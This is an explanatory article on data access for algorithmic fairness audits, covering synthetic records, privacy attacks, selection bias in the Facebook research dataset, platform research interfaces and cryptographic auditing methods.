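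*Beyond Internal Data* deals with missing group labels. Suppose a bank's file contains occupations and loan decisions, and a census contains occupations and race. The method draws an occupation for an artificial person, then draws a loan record from the bank's customers in that occupation and a race from the census data for it. This assumes that, within an occupation, race is unrelated to anything in the bank's file. If the bank approved 70% of white clerks and 50% of Black clerks, with equal numbers of each, the artificial file would show a 60% approval rate for both groups.

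This assumption caused little error in the tests. For one COMPAS test, the real and synthetic parity metrics by race agreed to three decimal places, although the errors for age in a German credit dataset were larger. But the researchers made their two files by splitting a single dataset, so both described the same population. Some of the shared columns were also very informative. The one in the census income data gave the person's place in the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife" that nearly reveal sex. A bank and a census bureau are unlikely to share a column that predicts race so well. The researchers acknowledge that the two files alone don't determine the answer and suggest calculating a range in future work. If the shared column reveals little about group membership, that range will probably be wide, as it is for guessed group labels.

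### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

An organisation can draw a million artificial applicants from a model fitted to a thousand real ones. An ordinary confidence interval would then be tiny, because the formula counts every row as a new person. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, show why this is wrong and derive a minimum correction. If n is the number of real records and m the number of artificial ones, the standard error has to be multiplied by:

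√(1 + m/n)

The 1 stands for the chance variation in drawing the artificial people, and m/n for the chance variation in the original sample, which no amount of drawing can remove. For the first hiring example, with 1,000 real applicants and a generator that preserves the gap on average, the correction gives these margins:

| Artificial applicants | Ordinary margin of error | Corrected margin | False alarms with the ordinary margin |
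|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 8.8 points | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 6.5 points | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 6.2 points | 85% |

The last column shows the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, which should be 5%. The corrected margin never falls below the 6.2 points that the real records would give.

The formula assumes that the generator's model has the right form and that its errors shrink with more data as fast as ordinary sampling error does. Neural networks don't meet the second condition, because their designers tune them to produce realistic records and accept some distortion in return. In tests on simulated medical data, Decruyenaere and colleagues found that these generators still led to too many false positives after the correction. They found the same problem with three generators designed for privacy, including PrivBayes.

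Statisticians have long had rules for combining results from several synthetic files, which use the differences between files to estimate the extra uncertainty. These rules work if the generator's model and the auditor's analysis both meet the necessary assumptions. For neural networks, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) proposes a correction to the data themselves, and Bi and colleagues report that it brings intervals close to their stated coverage. However, widening an interval does not correct the error caused by a lost link. In the hiring example without the table of groups by invitation, the interval would still be centred near −4.8 instead of −12.

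### What privacy synthetic records give

Synthetic records can reveal information about real people. Ponomareva and colleagues call the common assumption that they can't a dangerous misconception, because a generator can memorise its training data and produce near-copies of real records. Even without an exact copy, a synthetic file can contain unusually many records similar to a particular person's.

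An attacker can exploit this with a membership inference attack, which tries to establish whether someone was in the original data. That alone may be damaging if the data cover only people under investigation for fraud. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes a simple version for an attacker who knows a person's details and can run the same generator:

1. The attacker generates many synthetic files from data that include the person and many from data that don't.
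2. In each file, the attacker finds the artificial record closest to the person's real details and notes the distance.
3. The attacker picks the distance that best separates the two sets of files.
4. If the closest record in the published file is nearer than that, the attacker guesses that the person was in the data.

Organisations often run simpler checks, such as measuring how close the artificial records are to the real ones. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) notes that other researchers criticise these similarity checks for underestimating the risk. Passing one stronger test also proves little. Ward and Wang (2025) compared many attacks in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* and found that none was best for every generator and dataset. Bi and colleagues cite evidence that attacks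 succeed more often against people from underrepresented groups, because generators are more likely to memorise their records. Without differential privacy, then, the people whose treatment a synthetic file describes least accurately may also be the easiest to detect in it.

Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The limit applies to the noisy tables and holds whatever the organisation does with them afterwards, including fitting any model and drawing any number of records. Research cited by Decruyenaere and colleagues shows that without differential privacy, the risk grows with each additional synthetic file.

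The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 10 as reasonable and below 1 as strong. But at ε = 10, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 22,000, so the formal guarantee means very little and the organisation has to rely on testing the records with attacks. The guarantee also has to cover every step that uses the real data. Yuan and Wang write that they used half of their privacy budget for the tables of single columns and half for the tables of pairs, which leaves nothing for choosing the pairs. If they chose the pairs from exact data, as this suggests, their ε = 1 doesn't strictly cover the finished records. MST and PrivBayes reserve part of the budget for this choice.

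### When an audit can use them

Synthetic records made by the select-measure-generate method contain no more information about real people than the noisy tables they are generated from. If the auditor only wants parity metrics for groups chosen in advance, the organisation should publish those tables instead. The auditor gets the same information without the model's assumptions and can calculate the uncertainty exactly. Synthetic records are more useful when an auditor needs complete rows to submit to an algorithm, wants to explore the data before deciding what to ask, or is writing code for the organisation to run on the real records.

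Synthetic records can support a finding about disparities only if the generator preserves the table that joins group, decision and true outcome, and a similar table for each combination of characteristics the auditor plans to compare. Every group also has to be large enough for its counts to stand out from the noise. The holder should then calculate the parity metrics on both the real and the synthetic records and give the auditor the differences, adding noise to them if the privacy guarantee is to hold.

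A close match between the gaps in the synthetic and real records isn't sufficient if the real gap is small. The data holder can also change some decisions in a copy of the real data to create a known gap, refit the generator to that copy, and check whether the gap appears in the new synthetic records. Without such a test, an auditor shouldn't treat parity in synthetic records as evidence that an algorithm is fair.

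The auditor can't work out from the file how the holder made it, so the holder should disclose:

- the generator, its settings and any step that reduces disparities
- the tables or links that the generator preserved, and who chose them
- the number of real records in each group, and the number of artificial ones
- ε and δ, or a plain statement that the records have no formal guarantee
- whether the guarantee protects one row or everything about a person, and which steps it covers
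- whether it is defined by adding or removing a record or by replacing one, since the second is about twice as strong for the same ε
- which attacks the holder tried, and how well they worked against the smallest groups

If the holder used differential privacy both to choose the tables and to produce the counts, publishing the list of tables adds no privacy loss beyond the limit set by ε.

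## Who chooses the sample

Real, unaltered records can still mislead an auditor if they describe the wrong people. An audit's population is everyone its conclusion covers, such as all the applicants an employer's algorithm has evaluated. The pool is everyone whose record could have reached the auditor. If the pool or the final sample differs from the population in a way that changes the result, the audit has selection bias.

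Suppose the employer in the first hiring example used its algorithm both at headquarters and in its branches, but gives the auditor only the headquarters file:

| | Group A invited | Group B invited | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 |
| Branches | 100 of 200 (50%) | 52 of 200 (26%) | −24 points |
| All applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | −12 points |

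Every record in the headquarters file is correct, and the auditor finds perfect parity. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −8.5 to +8.5 points, which excludes the employer's true gap of −12 points. Drawing at random from the headquarters file wouldn't help, because it contains no branch applicants. The result is accurate for headquarters but not for the employer as a whole, so the audit report has to state which it describes.

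### How a privacy rule inflated fake news

One of the best-measured cases of selection bias comes from Facebook. In 2020 it released a dataset through Social Science One, a consortium that gives academics access to company data. According to King and Persily, who announced it, the dataset contains more than 10 trillion numbers about how people viewed and shared 38 million web links.

Facebook added differentially private noise to the counts and left out links that fewer than about 100 people had shared publicly, since some of those led to things like private photo albums. Most of the discussion at the time was about the noise. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the 100-share rule could bias results.

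They compared the dataset with data from the market research company Nielsen, which logs every page that a representative panel of Americans visits on desktop computers. The researchers took a random 1,000 links that panel members had clicked on Facebook in December 2018. Fake news sites accounted for 2.5% of these clicks, compared with 10% in Facebook's dataset. The researchers then looked for the same 1,000 links in Facebook's dataset:

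| Type of link | Share of Nielsen's sample | Found in Facebook's dataset | Share of the links found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 55% |

The last column follows from the other two. Each type's original share, multiplied by its chance of inclusion, has to be divided by the total of these products for all types. For fake news:

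2.5 × 0.84 / (2.5 × 0.84 + 24 × 0.50 + 74 × 0.23) = 2.1 / 31.1 ≈ 7%

People are more likely to share fake news publicly than a shop's advert, so the rule kept most fake news links and removed most links like the advert. An audit's sample is skewed in the same way if rejected applicants are less likely than invited ones to be in the file. The estimate of a fourfold exaggeration is rough because the sample contained only about 25 fake news links. The rule explains the rise from 2.5% to 7%, but not the rest of the rise to 10%.

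A lower threshold might not have helped much. When the researchers applied different thresholds to Nielsen's links, using a narrower count of public shares, the proportion of fake news had already risen from 5.1% at a threshold of one share to 7.4% at 100. They would prefer Facebook to drop the rule and rely on noise or, for rarely shared links, to name the website and hide the rest of the address.

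The rule also distorts trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* reports that monthly figures for 46 very different countries followed nearly identical paths from 2017 to 2021. It attributes this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which affected a link's chance of reaching 100 shares. Researchers still use the dataset; *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) used it to study 130,448 widely shared links.

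### The missing half of Facebook's American users

The dataset had another fault, which Facebook hadn't documented because it was unintentional. The US figures left out everyone whose political leaning Facebook couldn't detect, about half of its US users. Researchers had been using the data for two years by the time this came out in September 2021, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

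ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who found that the dataset didn't match a report on popular posts that Facebook had published that August. Facebook apologised to about three dozen researchers on a conference call. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which quotes the Washington Post, says the error affected an unknown number of papers but not the figures for other countries.

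The error affected some questions more than others. In *Cracking Open the News Feed*, Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) redid their study with the full data and compared the two versions. The faulty dataset contained 59.1% of all views and 77.3% of all shares, so the users it included shared far more than the others. But it contained almost the same proportion of shares for credible sources (77.4%) as for non-credible ones (77.1%). The error would therefore have made both totals much too low, but would have barely changed a comparison of how often people shared each type of source.

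Allen and colleagues had to revise a number. In their *Addendum to* the paper (2022), fake news falls from 10% to 7% of clicks in the corrected dataset, which is what the 100-share rule alone would produce. The exaggeration was therefore about threefold. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits the company's explanation that it was an accident. (One of the researchers declares a financial interest in Facebook.)

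Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) found in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that older and more conservative users saw more potential misinformation. They later added a note that their results cover only the half of users with a political score. Comparing liberals with conservatives required that score anyway, but comparing age groups didn't, so the age finding may not hold for everyone on Facebook.

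### What research interfaces leave out

Large platforms now let approved researchers search public posts through special interfaces, partly because EU law requires them to provide access. Each platform decides which posts researchers can sample through its interface.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured what two of these interfaces leave out. They ran a fake account on Instagram around the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. Software saved every post that the platforms recommended to the accounts, over 4,000 in total, along with all the data that came with each post. The researchers then compared this collection with what Meta, which owns Instagram, and TikTok make available through their official interfaces:

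| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts available to researchers | about 50% | about 75% |
| Data fields available for each post | 100 of 236 (42%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |
| Limit on queries | 1,000 a week | 1,000 a day |
| Limit on records | 500,000 a week, plus 500,000 comments | 100,000 a day |

The 50% figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. While the Instagram account was running, full access covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came from smaller ones. Meta lowered the cut-off to 1,000 in November 2024, which would exclude 11% of the same posts, and to 100 a year later, which would exclude 2.5%. The old rule could have distorted an audit of whether Instagram recommends women's and men's posts equally, if one sex had more small accounts than the other. Both companies' interfaces still exclude live broadcasts and posts designed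 to disappear within a day.

Most of the missing quarter of TikTok posts were probably no longer online, since only 77% of the posts were still up a week after the collection ended. Among political posts, 54% were still up, compared with 79% of the rest. These percentages imply that about a tenth of the posts were political, so the comparison may rest on few political posts. An auditor studying election misinformation especially needs the posts that moderators remove, but both companies require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available.

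The number of data fields is a cruder measure. The TikTok count comes from other researchers' work in 2023, and the Instagram count from a single post. Many of the missing fields may be useless to an auditor. Others appear from their names to record whether the platform restricted a post or detected AI-generated content. An auditor would need that information to compare how the platform treats different groups of users.

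The query limits also shrink the pool in practice. Each account was shown 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing a day. If finding each post took one query, following a single Instagram feed for a week would exceed Meta's limit. The ten most commented posts had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so collecting the comments on one post could take more than a week's allowance.

Two accounts that followed politics during elections can't represent every user's feed, so the percentages may be quite different for other topics.

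### Twenty auditors with different answers

An auditor who supplies the test cases doesn't depend on the audited organisation's choice of records, but the auditor's own pool may be just as unrepresentative. For example, a hospital has data only on its own patients, and an employer only on its own applicants. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 auditors who tested the same language model, each with a private set of cases. In one set of tests, the model labelled as toxic 44% of online comments that mentioned Muslims and 21% of those that mentioned Christians.

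The researchers varied how much the sets of cases differed between auditors. When the sets were nearly alike, the middle 90% of the auditors' estimates of the gap spanned 0.14, or 14 percentage points. When the sets were very different, that span was 1.81, close to the maximum of 2 (a gap can only lie between −1 and 1). Many auditors then saw a gap of the opposite sign, and a single auditor's estimate was almost worthless.

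Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two auditors test a hiring algorithm:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | +30 points |
| Auditor 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 36 of 95 (38%) | −12 points |
| Average of the two gaps | | | +9 points |
| Both auditors' counts added together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | −10 points |

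The average reverses the finding because it gives the first auditor's five people from group B as much weight as the second auditor's 95. Medians can also mislead. In one of the simulations, the true gap was 15 points and the auditors would call a model fair if the gap was 5 points or less. When they combined their results by taking the median rate for each group, they wrongly cleared the model in 15% of runs, even though every auditor was honest.

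Biswas and colleagues propose adding up the counts instead. Auditor i reports the number of cases from each group (Aᵢ and Bᵢ) and how many of them received a positive decision (aᵢ and bᵢ). The combined gap is:

Σbᵢ / ΣBᵢ − Σaᵢ / ΣAᵢ

This gives the same result that one auditor with all the cases would get, and nobody has to share individual records. In the full method, Auditopus, the auditors report in rounds, and each auditor's new counts carry less weight if they don't fit that auditor's earlier ones.

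The total is right only if the auditors' cases together represent the population, which the researchers assume. If none of the auditors has any rural patients, the combined figure leaves them out. If two auditors test the same person, that person counts twice, and no one can detect this from the totals alone. Adding the counts gives only the overall gap. If the auditors cover different jobs, that gap can mislead in the same way as a pooled hiring table, so the auditors should add the counts separately for each job.

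### Letting the auditor draw the sample

An audited organisation can also choose its sample deliberately. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) show that a sample chosen this way can look fair and representative. They advise auditors not to let the organisation pick the records freely, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more samples. They also recommend large samples and several different tests of representativeness, though passing these tests doesn't prove that a sample is representative.

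The organisation can give the auditor a list of everyone the algorithm judged, with a code and a group label for each person but no names or decisions. The auditor picks codes at random, and the organisation supplies those people's records and explains any it can't find. It has to lock the list before the draw, for instance with a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that exposes later changes. Most people's full records never leave the organisation.

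The group labels also let the auditor take more people from small groups. Suppose group A has 9,000 applicants and group B has 1,000, with invitation rates of 50% and 38%, and the auditor can get 1,000 records. A simple random draw would contain about 900 people from A and 100 from B, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points for the gap between the two rates. Drawing 500 from each group cuts the margin to about 6 points and doesn't bias the estimate of either group's rate.

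A random sample can't include people missing from the list it is drawn from, so someone with access to the organisation's own systems should check the list. Lafargue and colleagues give this role to a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, which can compare the auditor's sample with the full data and recalculate the parity metric.

The EU's rules for yearly audits of the largest platforms give auditors broad access. The recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) state that a platform should not influence how its auditor collects information, and should provide any data the audit needs, including personal data. They also count omissions among the misstatements an auditor should look for. These rules apply to auditors under contract to the platform, while researchers who rely on the public-post interfaces get far less access.

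### Checking totals and recording exclusions

An outsider without access to the full data can still compare totals with another source. Giglietto compared two of Facebook's own releases, and Allen and colleagues used Nielsen's panel. The Markup, an American newsroom, used its own panel of Facebook users for *How we investigated Facebook's most popular content* (2021). When it counted how many people saw links to each website, its top 20 was similar to the one Facebook had published. But when it counted how often each site appeared, many sensationalist sites ranked above mainstream news. The panel data therefore supported Facebook's ranking, but also showed that the ranking depended on the company's choice of measure.

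In a hiring audit, the software vendor's invoices might serve the same purpose. If the vendor charged the employer for 1,000 assessments and the headquarters file contains 600, the auditor can ask about the other 400. The comparison works best when the two sources are unlikely to miss the same people. Nielsen's data, for example, covered desktop computers but not phones. A data holder's terms can also restrict such comparisons. Meta forbids researchers to link its data with other datasets without written approval, and TikTok bars them from combining its data with outside information about individual users or devices.

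The data holder should also document every exclusion between the full population and the shared file. For each one, it should give the reason, who chose it, and how many people it removed from each group, broken down by the algorithm's decision. The entry for the headquarters file would list 200 branch applicants from group A, 100 of them invited, and 200 from group B, 52 of them invited. The auditor can add these counts to those in the file and recover the full 12-point gap without seeing any branch records. If any counts are small enough to expose a person, the holder can add noise to them.

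The documentation needs a date and a version number too. Bailey and colleagues analysed the Facebook dataset on the company's servers, where Facebook could change it at any time. Their version had 41.7 million links, while the original announcement had listed 38 million. They had no earlier copy, so they couldn't verify what else had changed. But even good documentation will omit any exclusion that the data holder hasn't noticed. Facebook had published its 100-share rule, so researchers could measure its effect, but only a comparison of totals revealed that half of Facebook's American users were missing.

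## Analysing data that never leaves its holder

An organisation can let an auditor analyse its real records without handing them over. The auditor might work in the organisation's offices, send code to its servers, or use cryptography that hides the records even from the computers that process them. None of these methods requires blurring, deleting or imitating records first.

### Two kinds of protection

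Input privacy means that whoever does the calculation can't read the records, and output privacy means that whoever gets the result can't learn much about any one person from it. A system can have either without the other.

Suppose two universities calculate exact summary tables from encrypted records that neither can read. An auditor who gets two versions of a table, one with a particular applicant and one without, can still subtract one from the other and learn that person's result. Encryption can't prevent this, because both tables are correct answers to the auditor's questions.

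Differentially private noise would prevent it, but noise alone doesn't protect the original data. If an employee calculates the table from a spreadsheet of names, races and test results and adds noise before publishing it, readers learn little about anyone. But the employee, and anyone who breaks into the computer, can still read the whole spreadsheet.

Some systems analyse data on users' own devices and also use added noise to protect the results. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes one such method, which Apple used to check a new feature for bias after releasing it. Because the analysis runs on users' devices, there is no central dataset to steal.

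### Secure rooms and remote code

An auditor using a secure room works on the data holder's premises and takes away only results. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked this way at the Dutch tax authority, where access took months to arrange.

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists other drawbacks. Researchers have to travel and accept legal liability, and their work is hard to repeat. Repeating it is hardest with a "data clean room", where the holder deletes the data and code after a fixed period. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops an alternative, so it has a reason to stress these problems.

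Its free software, PySyft, lets the auditor work remotely:

1. The data holder loads the real records onto a server it controls and gives the auditor mock records with the same columns.
2. The auditor writes code and tests it on the mock records.
3. The auditor sends the holder the code, with an explanation of the question.
4. The holder approves or refuses the request. It can also set automatic rules, such as a privacy budget.
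5. The server runs the approved code on the real records and returns only the result.

The mock records can be synthetic and don't have to match the real ones closely, because the auditor measures the gap between groups on the real data. An audit of the synthetic records themselves would be unreliable if the generator had lost the link between group and invitation.

Poor mock records can still lead the auditor to write unsuitable code. Suppose an auditor wants the average time that two groups wait for a benefit. A differentially private average needs an upper limit on each person's value, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one person could add to the total. If no mock record shows a wait of more than 10 days, the auditor might set the limit there, so that the code counts every longer wait as 10:

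| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who wait 5 days | 98% | 90% | |
| Share who wait 60 days | 2% | 10% | |
| True average wait | 6.1 days | 10.5 days | 4.4 days |
| Average with the 10-day limit | 5.1 days | 5.5 days | 0.4 days |

The code runs without an error, but 91% of the gap disappears. An auditor who can't look at the rows should therefore check the data first, for example by asking how many values in each group are blank or above the limit.

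### The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits

The best-known audits with these tools took place in 2023 under the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Four outside researchers, three in the US and one in the UK, studied the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

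According to OpenDP, the project behind the privacy software used at LinkedIn, the company's file had about 70 million rows, each describing the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. LinkedIn required differential privacy and set the privacy budget. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dailymotion provided 10 million recommendation records and chose to have its staff approve every query instead of using differential privacy. But *OpenMined*, the non-profit's case study on a UK government website, describes all the queries as differentially private. The two safeguards differ in an important way, because staff could easily approve two queries that look harmless but expose one person when one result is subtracted from the other.

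Dailymotion gives each video a score for violent and sexual content. Its main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos with all levels of this score, while two others recommended only videos scoring below 0.5. The top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations. The equivalent figure for LinkedIn's AI ranking was 25%, but LinkedIn's file covered only the first post in each session, so the two figures may not be comparable.

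At LinkedIn, the researchers found that technology, finance and law had a share of posts two to three times their share of US employment. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that their method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias, but the evidence is weak because people in these industries may use LinkedIn more. To isolate the algorithm's effect, an auditor would have to compare the posts it ranked first with all the posts it could have chosen. None of the reported results compares people by race or sex. The audits show that outsiders can analyse tens of millions of records remotely, but not yet that they can measure discrimination this way.

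The mock data also caused trouble at LinkedIn. Wagh and colleagues write that the researchers needed it to run their queries, but it was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values. The researchers had to send further requests to learn what the real data looked like. Under differential privacy, such requests use up some of the privacy budget that the audit needs.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenMined, the tool's developer. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the project's 2024 technical report, and all four also co-wrote the paper by Wagh and colleagues under an OpenMined affiliation. Beers and Toner's outside account, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), is also favourable, but they point out that the companies could refuse any question. They want legislation to require owners to accept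 important research that the owners would rather decline.

The auditor should therefore publish a list of refused requests. Recording which code produced each number also helps, because PySyft doesn't keep that connection. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that a code request can't be altered once submitted, but that results lose their link to it when the researcher retrieves them.

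### Adding up labels that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can read. The simplest form splits each number into random shares.

Suppose five job applicants tell a survey company which group they belong to, and the company codes group A as 0 and group B as 1. For each applicant, it draws a random number from 0 to 99 as the first share. It then chooses a second share so that the last two digits of the two shares' sum equal the applicant's code. One university gets all the first shares and another gets all the second shares.

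| Applicant | Invited | Label | First share | Second share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 37 | 64 | 101 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| 3 | No | 1 | 15 | 86 | 101 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| 5 | No | 1 | 71 | 30 | 101 |

The employer tells both universities that it invited applicants 1, 2 and 4. The first university adds up its shares for these three, gets 178 and reports the last two digits, 78. The second gets 123 and reports 23. These add up to 101, and the last two digits, 01, show that one of the invited applicants belongs to group B. The same procedure for all five applicants gives 64 and 39, which add up to 103, so three applicants belong to group B. The employer therefore invited one of the three people in group B and both people in group A.

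Neither university can work out anyone's label from its shares. A second share of 64 could come from a label of 1 and a first share of 37, or from a label of 0 and a first share of 36, and the company was equally likely to draw either number. Keeping only the last two digits is essential, because if the company simply added a random number from 0 to 99 to each label, a share of 100 could only belong to someone in group B.

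The result itself still reveals that the employer invited everyone in group A. The universities would have to add noise to the totals to prevent this.

Universities that pooled their shares could read every label, so the method depends on choosing organisations that won't pool them. Splitting the data into more shares can make this harder. Wagh and colleagues split each number three ways in a test with 1,000 simulated participants, and calculated the average of their sleep scores in about 59 seconds. But the paper is unclear about whether any two holders could recover a number. It sets a threshold of two shares, which normally means they could, yet it also states that they couldn't.

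Totals are enough for most parity metrics and take little computation. A council on women's employment in Boston has used the method to compare wages by sex and race without seeing any employer's figures. Multiplying hidden numbers requires the organisations to exchange extra messages, so running a whole model this way takes much more time and communication. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite an earlier test in which one prediction by a large image model took 30 seconds and gigabytes of communication.

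### Meta's encrypted measurement of race

Meta designed a system of this kind to find out whether its products work differently for people of different races. Alao, Bogen and colleagues (2021), in *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race*, set out the methods that the company was considering and piloting. Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, announced two of them, a version of the surname-and-address method and an encrypted survey. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains how the survey works:

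1. Some Instagram users in the US see an invitation to state their race or ethnicity. Those who accept go to an outside survey company, YouGov, which knows them only by a new random number.
2. YouGov stores each answer under this number but doesn't know whose account it is. Meta knows the account but doesn't see the answer.
3. YouGov splits the answers into shares, sends these to several outside institutions and deletes the originals within 30 days.
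4. Meta calculates a figure for each respondent, such as a classifier's output. It encrypts these figures, sends them to the institutions under the random numbers and asks for the total for one group.
5. The institutions calculate the total, add noise and return it in encrypted form. Meta decrypts a single number.

This design has both kinds of protection, since the shares hide people's answers and the noise limits what the total reveals. If Meta also gets the number of respondents in the group, it can calculate the group's average and compare it with another group's.

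The institutions are Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and, according to a 2022 update to Austin's announcement, Oasis Labs, a company that helped Meta develop the method. Nobody can recover an answer without all the shares, so the answers stay protected if even one institution refuses to pool its shares. But the design also relies on YouGov and Meta keeping their data apart until YouGov deletes the originals, because they could link answers to accounts if they combined their data before then.

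It is also a tool for Meta's own use. A committee of Meta employees chooses the questions, and Meta calculates the figures that go into the totals. An outside auditor could use the same design but would need to control the questions and have some way to check those figures. Meta's 2022 account gives no findings about any product.

### Whether people would give their data

Encrypted audits that rely on volunteers work only if enough people take part. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed 795 of the responses. They first explained with pictures how an encrypted audit of hiring software might work, and participants had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing. Participants then rated features of the audit on a seven-point scale, which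 the researchers converted to percentages:

| Feature | Higher-rated option | Lower-rated option |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymised, encrypted and split between organisations (86%) | Anonymised and encrypted only (76%) |
| Where the data are stored | Research centres (77%) | Commercial companies (57%) |
| Who runs the audit | Auditors and regulators (74%) | Makers of hiring software (64%) |
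| Payment | $5 gift card (80%) | None (40%) |
| Data collected | Group labels, hiring decisions and qualifications (75%) | Group labels only (67%) |
| Use of the data | Developing and testing the software (79%) | Testing only (72%) |

People preferred giving more data for more purposes. He and colleagues suggest that participants thought this would contribute more to fairness. This is encouraging for auditors who want to know why a gap exists, because they need data on people's qualifications as well as group labels.

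Participants also chose five times between two complete designs, with the option of rejecting both. Payment had the most influence on these choices (24% of the total), more than the type of protection (15%). When asked to rank the features directly, participants put protection first (19%) and payment near the bottom (8%). What people say matters to them is therefore a poor guide to what would persuade them to take part.

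These percentages are average ratings, so 86% doesn't mean that 86% of people would share their data. Nobody in the study donated real records. The participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, which may explain some of their interest in payment. Most (74%) had a university education. Few real applicants would get such a careful explanation or have to pass a quiz on it.

Non-white participants gave a rating of 80% to anonymisation and encryption without splitting, compared with 74% from white participants. If real participation differed in the same way, auditors could find it easier to get enough records from minority groups.

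A bigger risk is that participation depends on the algorithm's decision. He and colleagues describe a procedure that asks applicants for their data after the hiring process ends, when rejected applicants may be less willing to help. As with missing group labels, this could hide a gap, and encryption would not correct it.

### Protected hardware

Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The auditor and the audited organisation first check a certificate from the processor that identifies the program inside the enclave. They then send encrypted data that only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave runs the program and releases only the result.

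A secure enclave lets both sides of an audit keep secrets. Beers and Toner describe a trial by OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Both had to approve the code, and the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only that code. The evaluation took under two hours once everything was set up. The model, GPT-2 from 2019, and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure but not its use on real secrets. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work.

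In a fairness audit, the secret questions could be test applicants with known group labels. The organisation couldn't prepare its algorithm for them, and the auditor wouldn't have to reveal anyone's race to the organisation.

Enclaves add little computing time. In older tests cited by Scaramuzza and colleagues, predictions inside an enclave took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary ones. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the data and make the results unreliable.

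### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets an organisation convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. For an audit of a hiring model, it could work like this:

1. The organisation publishes a commitment to its model, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, but the organisation can't change them without breaking the match.
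2. The auditor chooses test records and asks for the model's invitation rate in each group.
3. The organisation's software rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, C(x, w) = y. Here x is what the auditor may see, such as the test records and the commitment, w is the secret set of parameters, and y is the result.
4. The software produces a short proof that the organisation knows a w that satisfies the equation and matches the commitment.
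5. The auditor's software checks the proof.

The check can be much faster than the calculation because many systems turn all the steps into a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the check uses a point chosen at random from p possibilities, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most d/p. If d is one million and p is about 10⁷⁶, which is a typical size, this probability is practically zero.

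Producing the proof is slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a very small model with 110 parameters. An ordinary prediction took about 5 millionths of a second and a proof took 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long. The auditor could check the proof in about 0.15 seconds. At 0.6 seconds per proof, proving one prediction for each of 1,000 applicants would take about ten minutes, and proving 66,500, as many as in the simulated New York audit file, would take 11 hours. These times are acceptable for an annual audit of a simple model.

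How long proofs take for larger models is less certain. The researchers report proofs in about 8 seconds for image models with up to 3.5 million parameters. But this time barely changed when the amount of calculation grew thirtyfold, so it is a poor guide to how long bigger models would take. They also timed only single predictions, not a complete fairness audit.

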